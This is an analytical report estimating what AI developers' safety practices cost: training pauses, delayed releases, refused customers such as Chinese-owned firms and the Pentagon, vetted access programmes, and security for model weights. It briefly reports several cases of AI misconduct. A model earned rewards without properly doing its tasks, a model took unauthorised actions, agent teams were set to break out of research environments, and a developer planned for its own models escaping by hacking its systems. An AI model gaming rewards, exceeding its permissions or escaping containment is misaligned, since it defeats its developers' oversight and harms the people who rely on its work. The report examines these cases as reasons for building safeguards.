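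OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. This estimate excludes the cost of the paused research, and OpenAI would have needed to investigate even if it had paused nothing. The cost of Astra's late release is also hard to calculate because the planned date was unclear when OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

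OpenAI's annualised revenue still rose by 35 per cent, to more than $40 billion, in the quarter that included the August pause, IBTimes Australia reported. Much of the growth was credited to GPT-5.6, which had come out in July. A pause in training doesn't take existing models off the market, so any lost sales would come later.

GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed GPT-6 Astra by only a few weeks or months. Judging by its version number, it was probably a modest improvement and might not have added much revenue. But dropping it gave rivals more time with a better product. In October, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI's version 6.2, and predicted an impressive fourth quarter for Anthropic. This is one commentator's opinion, and no published sales figures isolate the effect of dropping the release.

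Rivals can also use a developer's pause to promote themselves. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but there appears to be no public figure for the cost of the delay. OpenAI had earlier spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when the company faced less competition.

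### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 gives some idea of what a developer loses in sales when a model is off the market. Reuters reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying with a US government order of 12 June 2026. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Although the withdrawal wasn't one of Anthropic's safety practices, its effect on sales should resemble that of a late launch, because the model had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have come to depend on it.

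IBTimes Australia reported that the order largely caused a measurable slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in June, and that revenue then rebounded. The article doesn't give the size of the slowdown, but published figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, or about $3.9 billion and $5.4 billion a month. At a constant growth rate, June revenue would have been about $4.6 billion.

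Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter was about $11.6 billion. Subtracting May's revenue leaves roughly $7.6 billion for April and June together, so the estimate for June depends on April's revenue.

| Assumed April revenue | June revenue, by subtraction | June shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| $3.0bn | $4.6bn | None |
| $3.3bn | $4.3bn | $0.3bn |
| $3.9bn | $3.7bn | $0.9bn |

The middle row assumes that revenue grew from April to May at the average rate of the next two months. The bottom row assumes no growth from April to May, which is unlikely for a company whose revenue more than doubled that quarter. The table could be wrong if Anthropic based its annualised figures on a few weeks rather than a full month, and it would understate the loss if July's revenue had not fully recovered.

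A second estimate uses Fable's later share of business spending in Ramp's data, which was 11 per cent. If Fable had brought in that share of revenue in June, its 19-day absence would have blocked about $320 million of sales. Customers could do much of the same work with Opus 4.8 at half the price, so the loss after counting Opus 4.8 sales would be nearer $160 million, or about 1.4 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The middle row of the table is equivalent to 2.6 per cent.

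These estimates may overstate the cost of an ordinary delay, because the order could have deterred customers. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a research note quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. A company that postpones its own launch doesn't create this fear. Anthropic's prospectus also warned that such government measures could harm its reputation whatever the outcome.

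However, OpenAI and Google were subject to the same government, so a customer worried about sudden withdrawals had no obviously safer American supplier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation, told Axios that this uncertainty was a big advantage for open models. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that OpenAI might also hesitate over its next launch. If OpenAI had waited, Anthropic would have lost fewer customers to it than a developer that delays alone would lose to its rivals.

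Fable's absence also saved Anthropic some money. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that subscribers were due to have the model at no extra cost until 22 June, and Axios noted that it was expensive to run. Anthropic therefore avoided providing an expensive service at no extra charge for about ten of the 19 days. But most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so this saving probably offset only a small part of the loss.

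Shortly after the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch expected most of Anthropic's business to be unaffected. Claude Code, the fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover. The bigger risk was a long suspension. FutureSearch kept its median forecast for Anthropic's stock market listing near mid-December 2026 but moved the late end of its range from May 2027 to April 2028. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026.

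Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April but limited it to a small group of organisations, then released Fable 5 to the public in June after adding safeguards (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*). At the same rate of $160 million per 19 days, a two-month wait would have cost about $500 million in sales. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic had less revenue in the spring and used some of that time to build the safeguards needed for a public release. This estimate counts as guessed on the scale used here, because nobody knows how well Mythos would have sold in April.

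### Whether paused training wastes chips

A training pause delays a release only if the release depends on the paused training. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, one day after disclosing its pause. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before and was in final checks. The pause would then have affected a later model, and its cost wouldn't appear in the summer's sales.

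Anthropic had also paused some cybersecurity tests, but according to the same commentary, the pause in reinforcement learning was plausibly much more expensive. Tests use little computing compared with a large training run, but they can delay a launch if the developer won't release a model without the results.

During a pause, a developer still has to pay for most of its chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.6 billion, or roughly $250 million a week, on compute and infrastructure, excluding the cost of serving customers. If a pause left a tenth of that capacity idle for four weeks, Anthropic would waste about $100 million.

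The developer could recover this money by using the chips to serve customers. Each dollar of serving cost brings in almost $7 of sales, so moving a seventh of the idle capacity would bring in about $100 million if enough customers were waiting. The research would still be late, but a developer short of chips might earn more revenue during a pause than without one.

Switching chips from training to serving customers isn't always practical. A large training cluster may be in the wrong place or have the wrong software, and a two-week pause may end before engineers finish the switch. Giving the chips to other research is usually easier. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and customer-facing work during its August pause, and moved safety and alignment research to its newly secured systems first. In September, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. OpenAI's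 *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute", so at least some of the capacity stayed in use.

There appear to be no published figures for how many chips either company left idle, so "great cost" could refer mainly to engineers' time, unused hardware or late research.

Discarding completed training wastes computing more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. It restarted from a copy saved before the model had learned to do this. Anthropic had already used the computing capacity, so it couldn't sell it to anyone else.

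A freeze on changes can cost less. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs and checks them. Training on approved tasks could in principle continue. Anthropic found problems in over 10 per cent of the tasks, some of which were broken or badly set up. Fixing those presumably made the model more useful as well as safer, so only part of the month's work counts as a cost of safety.

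The safeguards that allow training to restart can also slow it permanently. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored inference. If a ten-week training run consisted entirely of such inference and OpenAI had no spare chips, the run would take twelve weeks. The real delay should be shorter, because part of each run goes into updating the model's weights. But the delay recurs with every run, so after a few runs the total could exceed the two weeks OpenAI lost in August.

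### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart; a delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

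Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear whether both delays affected the same model.

Pretraining comes first, so delaying it is likely to delay every later stage. Delays may also set developers back more than they used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

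For a rough estimate of the lost profit, take Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $1.3 billion a week and its 85 per cent margin after serving costs. Suppose the new model would add between 5 and 20 per cent to revenue:

- At 5 per cent: 6 × $65 million × 0.85 = about $330 million
- At 20 per cent: 6 × $260 million × 0.85 = about $1.3 billion

These amounts cover one launch. Each later model released six weeks late would add to them, as would customers leaving for a rival. The 5 and 20 per cent are assumptions, so this estimate also counts as guessed.

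Investors showed no sign of worrying about such a loss, but the rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that the delay was cheap, let alone profitable. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to close at $106.45, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) linked the rise to the news of the delay. For a company worth about $1.4 trillion, a rise of that size adds more than $200 billion, well over a hundred times the higher estimate above. The delay alone can hardly explain it, unless investors took it as a sign of something else, such as a very capable model or a lower risk of disaster. Amodei announced the delay in a long essay that called for new regulation of the whole industry, which may also have affected the price.

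### Weak products and scarce chips

Developers also delay models because the models perform badly or because there aren't enough chips to run them. Safety is a more flattering explanation than either, so developers have an incentive to cite it. When a delay has several causes, only the extra time added by safety practices counts as a cost of safety.

If Anthropic's chip shortage would have kept Mythos from the public for one of the two months anyway, safety concerns added only one month to the delay. This is plausible, because the model was expensive to run. But the public version came out with new safeguards against the danger Anthropic had named in April, which fits the safety reason it gave for the delay. To separate the two causes, outsiders would need to know how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had that spring.

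The evidence that safety concerns caused a delay is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety framework defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability and required stronger safeguards for models that reached it. OpenAI announced that Astra might reach that level, tightened security and monitoring, and released the model soon after deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. Weak performance probably doesn't explain the delay, since Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws.

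The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because a model that takes unauthorised actions is both dangerous and a bad product. A bank wouldn't want an agent that changes its records without permission, even if the bank cared nothing about wider risks. OpenAI might have had to fix this problem before it could sell the model to such customers, in which case part of the delay was ordinary quality control.

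The causes thezvi suggested for Anthropic's slow third quarter, such as unpopular models and strong competition, fit the timing better than the company's pause in training does. The pause fell in the same quarter, so it could easily be mistaken for the cause, but a pause in August would mostly affect models that Anthropic had not yet released.

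## Customers and countries refused

Developers sometimes refuse to sell a finished model to a willing buyer even when they have spare capacity. Anthropic has done this for three reasons.

- **Ownership or country.** It refuses companies controlled from China and several other countries, and so loses everything they would have spent.
- **Use.** It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. Refusing a use should cost only the spending on that use, but the Pentagon would not buy on those terms at all.
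- **Vetting.** It reserves some cybersecurity and biology capabilities for customers it has checked, and loses sales to those who fail the check or never apply.

### Companies controlled from China

Before September 2025, Anthropic already did not sell to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but some of them bought access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this on 4 September. The new rule bars sales to any company controlled by owners in such a country, including any company they own more than 50 per cent of, wherever it operates. It could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. The Decoder reported that no major US AI company had adopted such a policy before.

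Anthropic explained that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also wanted to stop these companies from using distillation to improve their own models. The second reason also protects Anthropic from competitors, so only part of the lost revenue counts as a cost of safety.

An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that means $200 million to $300 million, it can be compared with the run rate of nearly $4.5 billion that Big Technology reported for July 2025:

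- $200 million ÷ $4.5 billion = 4.4 per cent
- $300 million ÷ $4.5 billion = 6.7 per cent

This would make the ban one of the most expensive safety practices of its time relative to revenue, but it is unclear what period the executive's figure covers. If it was a forecast for the following year, when revenue was $35 billion, the ban would have cost less than 1 per cent of that year's revenue.

Amodei (2026) later gave a figure that sounds a little higher, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had forgone "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Again, he didn't say what period the figure covered, and he had a reason to choose the larger-sounding phrase because he was defending the company's record on national security. Both figures are inferred at best on this report's scale.

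### How much of the refused demand was lost

The sales a developer refuses can be much larger than the sales it loses:

revenue lost = refused demand × share reachable without the ban × share that doesn't evade it × share that no other buyer replaces

Much Chinese demand was already out of reach. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, where Alibaba, Baidu and others had built their own models. An estimate based on the size of the Chinese market would therefore greatly overstate the cost of the ownership ban. The executive's figure probably doesn't have this problem, since it seems to describe customers that Anthropic was about to lose.

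Anthropic warned in its prospectus that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, and that Beijing could restrict American models in return, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). If US law required Anthropic to refuse these customers, its own policy of refusing them would no longer cost it anything extra.

Some customers will evade the ban. Free Malaysia Today reported that people in China reach Claude and ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A company can also conceal who owns it, and Anthropic told investors that its checks on customers vary by sales channel (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Anthropic still earns revenue from customers who evade the ban and still bears the risk they pose, so evasion reduces both the ban's cost and the protection it provides.

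Other buyers may take the capacity that refused customers would have used. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described "exponential growth in demand" in the week of the ban, so refusing ByteDance may mostly have shifted scarce capacity to other customers.

Suppose that Anthropic could have reached all of $250 million in refused demand, that a fifth of it evaded the ban, and that other buyers replaced half of the rest:

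$250 million × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = $100 million

At the 85 per cent margin of early 2026, this is $85 million of profit. The shares are guesses, but plausible values can cut the headline figure by more than half.

Anthropic was also growing fast enough to absorb the loss. Its annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, about $775 million a month. At that pace, ten days of growth would replace $250 million of annual sales. The ban still had a cost, because with enough chips Anthropic could have kept its Chinese-owned customers and still grown as fast.

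### The Pentagon dispute

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Department insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

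In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" into all AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble scattered public records into a full picture of someone's life. He also offered to help the Department move to another provider.

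President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Amodei wrote that the Department would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". On those terms, OpenAI or any other supplier would have to accept the clause Anthropic had rejected before it could take over Claude's work. According to the Department's own account in Fortune, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models by mid-June. It also announced that it would no longer depend on a single provider.

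Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).
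- In Washington, an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. It was applying a procurement law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk, which doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intentions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

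For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's order still blocks the other designation. The Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### From one contract to "multiple billions"

When Anthropic sued in March, its executives gave the courts several estimates of what the company could lose. The Standard reported these estimates in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

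| Business at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150m of annual recurring revenue |
| All Pentagon work in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| All public-sector customers in 2026 | More than $500m of annual recurring revenue |
| Defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50 to 100 per cent of their spending |
| Anthropic's whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

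The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses several times. They also rest on different evidence. Anthropic could look up its Pentagon contracts, but Rao's estimate of billions depended on how many customers would take the most extreme view of the ban and drop Claude altogether.

The commercial losses executives could identify were much smaller. One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. These total about $300 million if none overlap, and most of that was business Anthropic had hoped to win. More than 100 corporate customers had also contacted the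 company with concerns, though they may well stay.

The government business looks small next to Anthropic's later revenue. The company's annual run rate was roughly $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News, and its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion.

| | Share of February run rate | Share of annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts ($150m) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
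| All public-sector business ($500m) | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Losing every government customer would thus have cost Anthropic less than 1 per cent of its revenue by the autumn. This may understate the long-term loss, because the company's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January, and it had projected several billion dollars of public-sector business within five years. However, one month's growth is a weak basis for a five-year forecast.

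If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, it would have been about a fifth of the February run rate, but only 9 per cent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. The estimate could still have been right, since revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Lin also blocked the government's actions within weeks, so the effect the full ban would have had is unknown.

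*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. The prospectus gave no amount. This suggests that Anthropic had not already lost billions of dollars of sales to the dispute, since it would have had trouble leaving out a loss that large.

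Rao had also told the court that the designation could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. But by early June Anthropic had received another $65 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $965 billion, so the dispute clearly didn't cut the company off from capital, whatever its effect on sales.

### The lost contract and the retaliation

Anthropic had probably never earned anything from the two uses it refused, because its Pentagon contracts had always excluded them. The company said these exceptions had not affected a single government mission. It lost revenue because the Pentagon would not buy Claude for any purpose, including intelligence analysis and planning, while the exceptions remained.

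Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers if it disliked Anthropic's terms, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Any buyer can do this, so the ordinary cost of Anthropic's refusal is the loss of the Pentagon contracts. At a margin of 85 per cent, $150 million in annual revenue yields about $128 million in profit, minus whatever Anthropic earned by selling the same capacity to someone else. The $200 million contract value often mentioned in news reports was a ceiling, and the Pentagon might never have spent the full amount.

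The courts disagreed about the cause of the remaining losses. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the designation she struck down. The Washington court concluded that the order before it resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). If Lin is right, a developer that kept the same limits but said little in public might have lost only its contracts, but if the Washington court is right, the limits themselves lead to exclusion from contractors' Pentagon work.

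For Anthropic the total is the same on either account, because without the two limits there would have been no dispute. The distinction matters more to a rival that is considering similar limits. It would expect to lose the contract, and it would risk losing much more:

expected cost = lost contract + probability of retaliation × loss from retaliation

If the contract is worth $150 million and retaliation would cost $3 billion, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation adds as much to the expected cost as losing the contract does, and a 20 per cent chance adds four times as much. A government that wants to discourage such limits may therefore not need to punish companies often.

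Retaliation also affects sales to customers who don't object to Anthropic's limits. Anthropic assured customers that the designation applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, but this probably did little to reassure contractors whose lawyers had to confirm it. The Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. A company with 50 engineers on defence work may find it easier to ban Claude for all 5,000 of its engineers than to keep it out of the defence work alone.

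Some of these sales could return if Anthropic wins its appeal, but a contractor that has retrained its staff on another model has little reason to switch back. Any customers Anthropic gained because of the dispute reduce its net cost.

### Selling dangerous capabilities to vetted customers

Anthropic told investors that its trusted access programmes are one of its protections against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. One such programme gives vetted partners access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5.

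Whether such a programme costs or makes money depends on what the developer would do without it. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, has a model that can find and exploit software flaws. If Larkfield sold this capability to anyone who wanted it, 3,000 customers would each spend an extra $50,000 a year, at a margin of 70 per cent. With vetting, 1,000 customers would apply and 600 would pass. Each application would cost $5,000 to check, and monitoring the approved customers would cost $4 million a year.

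| Policy | Paying customers | Profit before vetting | Cost of vetting and monitoring | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to anyone | 3,000 | $105m | – | $105m |
| Sell to vetted customers | 600 | $21m | $9m | $12m |
| Sell to no one | 0 | – | – | $0 |

Trusted access earns Larkfield $12 million a year more than withholding the capability would, and $93 million less than selling to anyone would. If Larkfield considers an open release too dangerous under any circumstances, the comparison with withholding is the right one, because the $105 million from selling to anyone was never available. The programme then recovers part of what Larkfield had already decided to give up.

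Larkfield spends $9 million on vetting but loses $84 million in profit on the 2,400 customers it doesn't serve. Only 400 of them failed the check, and the other 2,000 never applied, perhaps because the form was long, the wait was uncertain or they didn't want to explain their work. Making it easier to apply could therefore recover more money than making each check cheaper.

Vetting also favours large customers. Since 40 per cent of applicants fail, Larkfield spends about $8,300 on checks for each customer it approves. At a 70 per cent margin, that customer must spend almost $12,000 extra before Larkfield breaks even. A bank will easily spend that much, but an independent security researcher may not, however trustworthy, so a developer that considers only profit has little reason to process her application.

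A small access programme can still capture much of the demand for a model. Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The company already had more than 300,000 business customers in 2025, but five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. If the vetted organisations include some of the largest buyers, Anthropic may lose only modest revenue by refusing everyone else.

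Checking a biology customer is probably harder than checking a security customer. A security company can show that it owns the network it wants to test or has the owner's permission. A biologist can prove that she works at a university, but that is little evidence of what she will do with a method for altering a virus. A single mistaken approval could also do much more harm in biology. A developer might reasonably spend more on each biology check and approve fewer applicants, both of which would raise the cost per approved customer.

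Outsiders can only guess at the cost for Anthropic without knowing how many customers apply, what share pass, and how much they spend beyond their ordinary use of Claude. An estimate must also avoid counting the same loss twice. When a chemist outside the programme asks Fable about drug design and gets an answer from Opus instead, the lost revenue is already part of the cost of blocked requests. If she then passes the vetting and Fable answers her, that cost falls.

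A developer eventually recovers more of the revenue it gave up by refusing customers when those customers have fewer alternatives. A security company may wait and apply again next year if no rival sells the capability openly. But if an open model offers something similar four months later, the company can download it, and the developer has probably lost the sale for good.

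## Protecting model weights and internal systems

A company that a developer refuses to serve could still get the model by stealing its weights. It could then run the model without classifiers, monitoring or a usage policy, and the developer could not take it back. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes frontier weights as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour, but a thief would pay only for the computing to run them.

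Model weights are easier to protect than ideas because the files are terabytes in size and no one can memorize them. But developers also have to protect research methods, customer data and their training systems, where an intruder could sabotage a model instead of copying it. Potential attackers include amateur hackers, employees and foreign intelligence agencies, and Anthropic now also plans for the possibility that its own models will escape by hacking its systems.

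### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Equipment added | Staff added | Working restrictions added |
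|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, a cloud provider's data centres | Basic training and incident response | People get only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers | Qualified staff always available, outside reviewers | Strict rules for remote work, logging of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Devices used only for weights | An elite outside team that attacks the system, an insider-threat programme | Access through software that hinders copying, approval by several people |
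| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving it | Specialists who can find unknown software flaws | No unauthorised devices, delayed review of some actions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware | More guards, protection for key employees | Supervision for everyone, security before availability |

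To reach SL2, a developer mostly has to apply good industry practice everywhere. At SL3, it has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, so fewer people can have direct access to the weights. At SL4, it no longer relies on software for the most important protections and moves them into hardware, which may change how it builds its data centres. RAND expected the step to SL4 to reduce productivity far more than the earlier steps. The number of independent layers of defence also rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

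RAND judged SL5, the highest security level, impossible in 2024. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. She co-led the SL5 Task Force, an industry group preparing for SL5, but her estimate was informal and is now well over a year old.

The effect of limiting outgoing data depends on the kind of work. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte a second leave the building. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights. Text takes about 4 bytes per token, so the same link could carry 250,000 tokens a second, or about 5,000 answers at once. But training one model across several sites requires exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights, and each exchange of that size would also take 23 days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would barely affect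 legitimate work or severely harm it, and each side could be right about different kinds of work.

### Estimating the cost of the highest levels

No one appears to have published a dollar estimate for reaching any of RAND's five security levels. RAND notes only that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one to the next. The most detailed guide to SL5, the highest level, is a draft titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer would need a network with no outside connections, rooms shielded against leaking radio signals, and separate enclaves for the weights.

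The figures below are rough estimates for a large developer, based on the assumptions in the second column.

| Cost | Main assumption | Estimate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Security adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | $85m to $850m a year | Guessed |
| Security staff | Two people always present in each secure area | $3m a year per area | Guessed |
| Slower research | Research slows by 10 per cent | $330m to $1.3bn a year | Guessed |
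| Waiting compute | 100 megawatts stand idle | $10m to $15m a week | Inferred |

For purchases, Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the cost of owning and running an AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt. The 1 to 10 per cent figure is an assumption. Some of the equipment isn't on sale yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 needs, and that chip makers take years to add them.

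The staff estimate comes from the draft's rule that two authorised people must always be present in a secure area. If this means staffing the area around the clock, each area would need 17,520 staff hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs. At $300,000 per job, twenty areas would cost $60 million a year. The developer would also need people to vet and monitor employees. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet them well enough without government help.

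Slower research could easily cost more. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes, where people see only what their own task requires, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but she gave no figure. If access rules slowed research by 10 per cent, a year's work would take nearly six weeks longer (52 ÷ 0.9 = 57.8 weeks), so the table uses the earlier estimate for Anthropic's six-week training delay.

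Developers can reduce this loss by changing how people work with the weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, where staff must test and sign all code before it runs. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers could still try out code without a full human review. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights, and some wanted a few dozen at most. RAND argued that secure interfaces would greatly ease the conflict between security and research access, since a researcher can often use a model without being able to copy its weights.

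There is better evidence for the cost of idle compute. Epoch AI's inputs imply that electricity makes up only about $0.6 million of the $8.5 million annual cost per megawatt, so idle chips still cost more than 90 per cent as much as busy ones. A hundred idle megawatts would cost about $15 million a week. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a data centre of that size a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $10 million for each week of delay. A late opening may also postpone some expenses, which would explain the lower figure.

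SL5 might also prevent a developer from selling its best model. Thiergart asked whether a developer could still run inference at all at SL5, and RAND called for new hardware to make it possible. If Anthropic had to withdraw a model with Fable's 11 per cent share of spending, about $7.5 billion of annual sales would be at risk, although many customers would switch to a weaker model. Withdrawing the model would probably cost more than everything in the table.

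However, Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer whose models do nearly all of its AI research. They expect such models to be worth more for that research than for sales to customers. Sales lost to isolation would then matter relatively less, but any slowdown in research would matter more.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, by 2028 or 2029. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a developer has to spend some of the money before it knows whether it will need SL5.

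### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Anthropic disclosed this on 31 August.

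Suppose each engineer costs Anthropic between $400,000 and $1 million a year, including shares and overheads:

- Low: 150 × $400,000 = $60 million a year
- High: 150 × $1 million = $150 million a year

If the engineers were away for about three months, their pay for that time was between $15 million and $38 million. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so its loss was the product work they would have done. That work was presumably worth more than their pay, or Anthropic would have had little reason to employ them on it.

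For a rough value, suppose the postponed features would have added 0.5 to 2 per cent to revenue and arrived three months late. With second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion and a margin of 85 per cent, the lost profit is:

- Low: $11.6 billion × 0.005 × 0.85 = $49 million
- High: $11.6 billion × 0.02 × 0.85 = $197 million

These totals already include the engineers' pay, which accounts for $15 million to $38 million. The other $34 million to $159 million is what the product work would have earned beyond that pay. If the disruption had lasted a year, the total would have been about $200 million to $790 million.

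Anthropic disclosed the number of engineers, but their pay and the value of the features are assumptions, so the totals count as guessed. The totals also leave out the researchers, whose number Anthropic didn't disclose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says many of its goals need large efforts across the company, which suggests the security team's budget alone would understate the cost.

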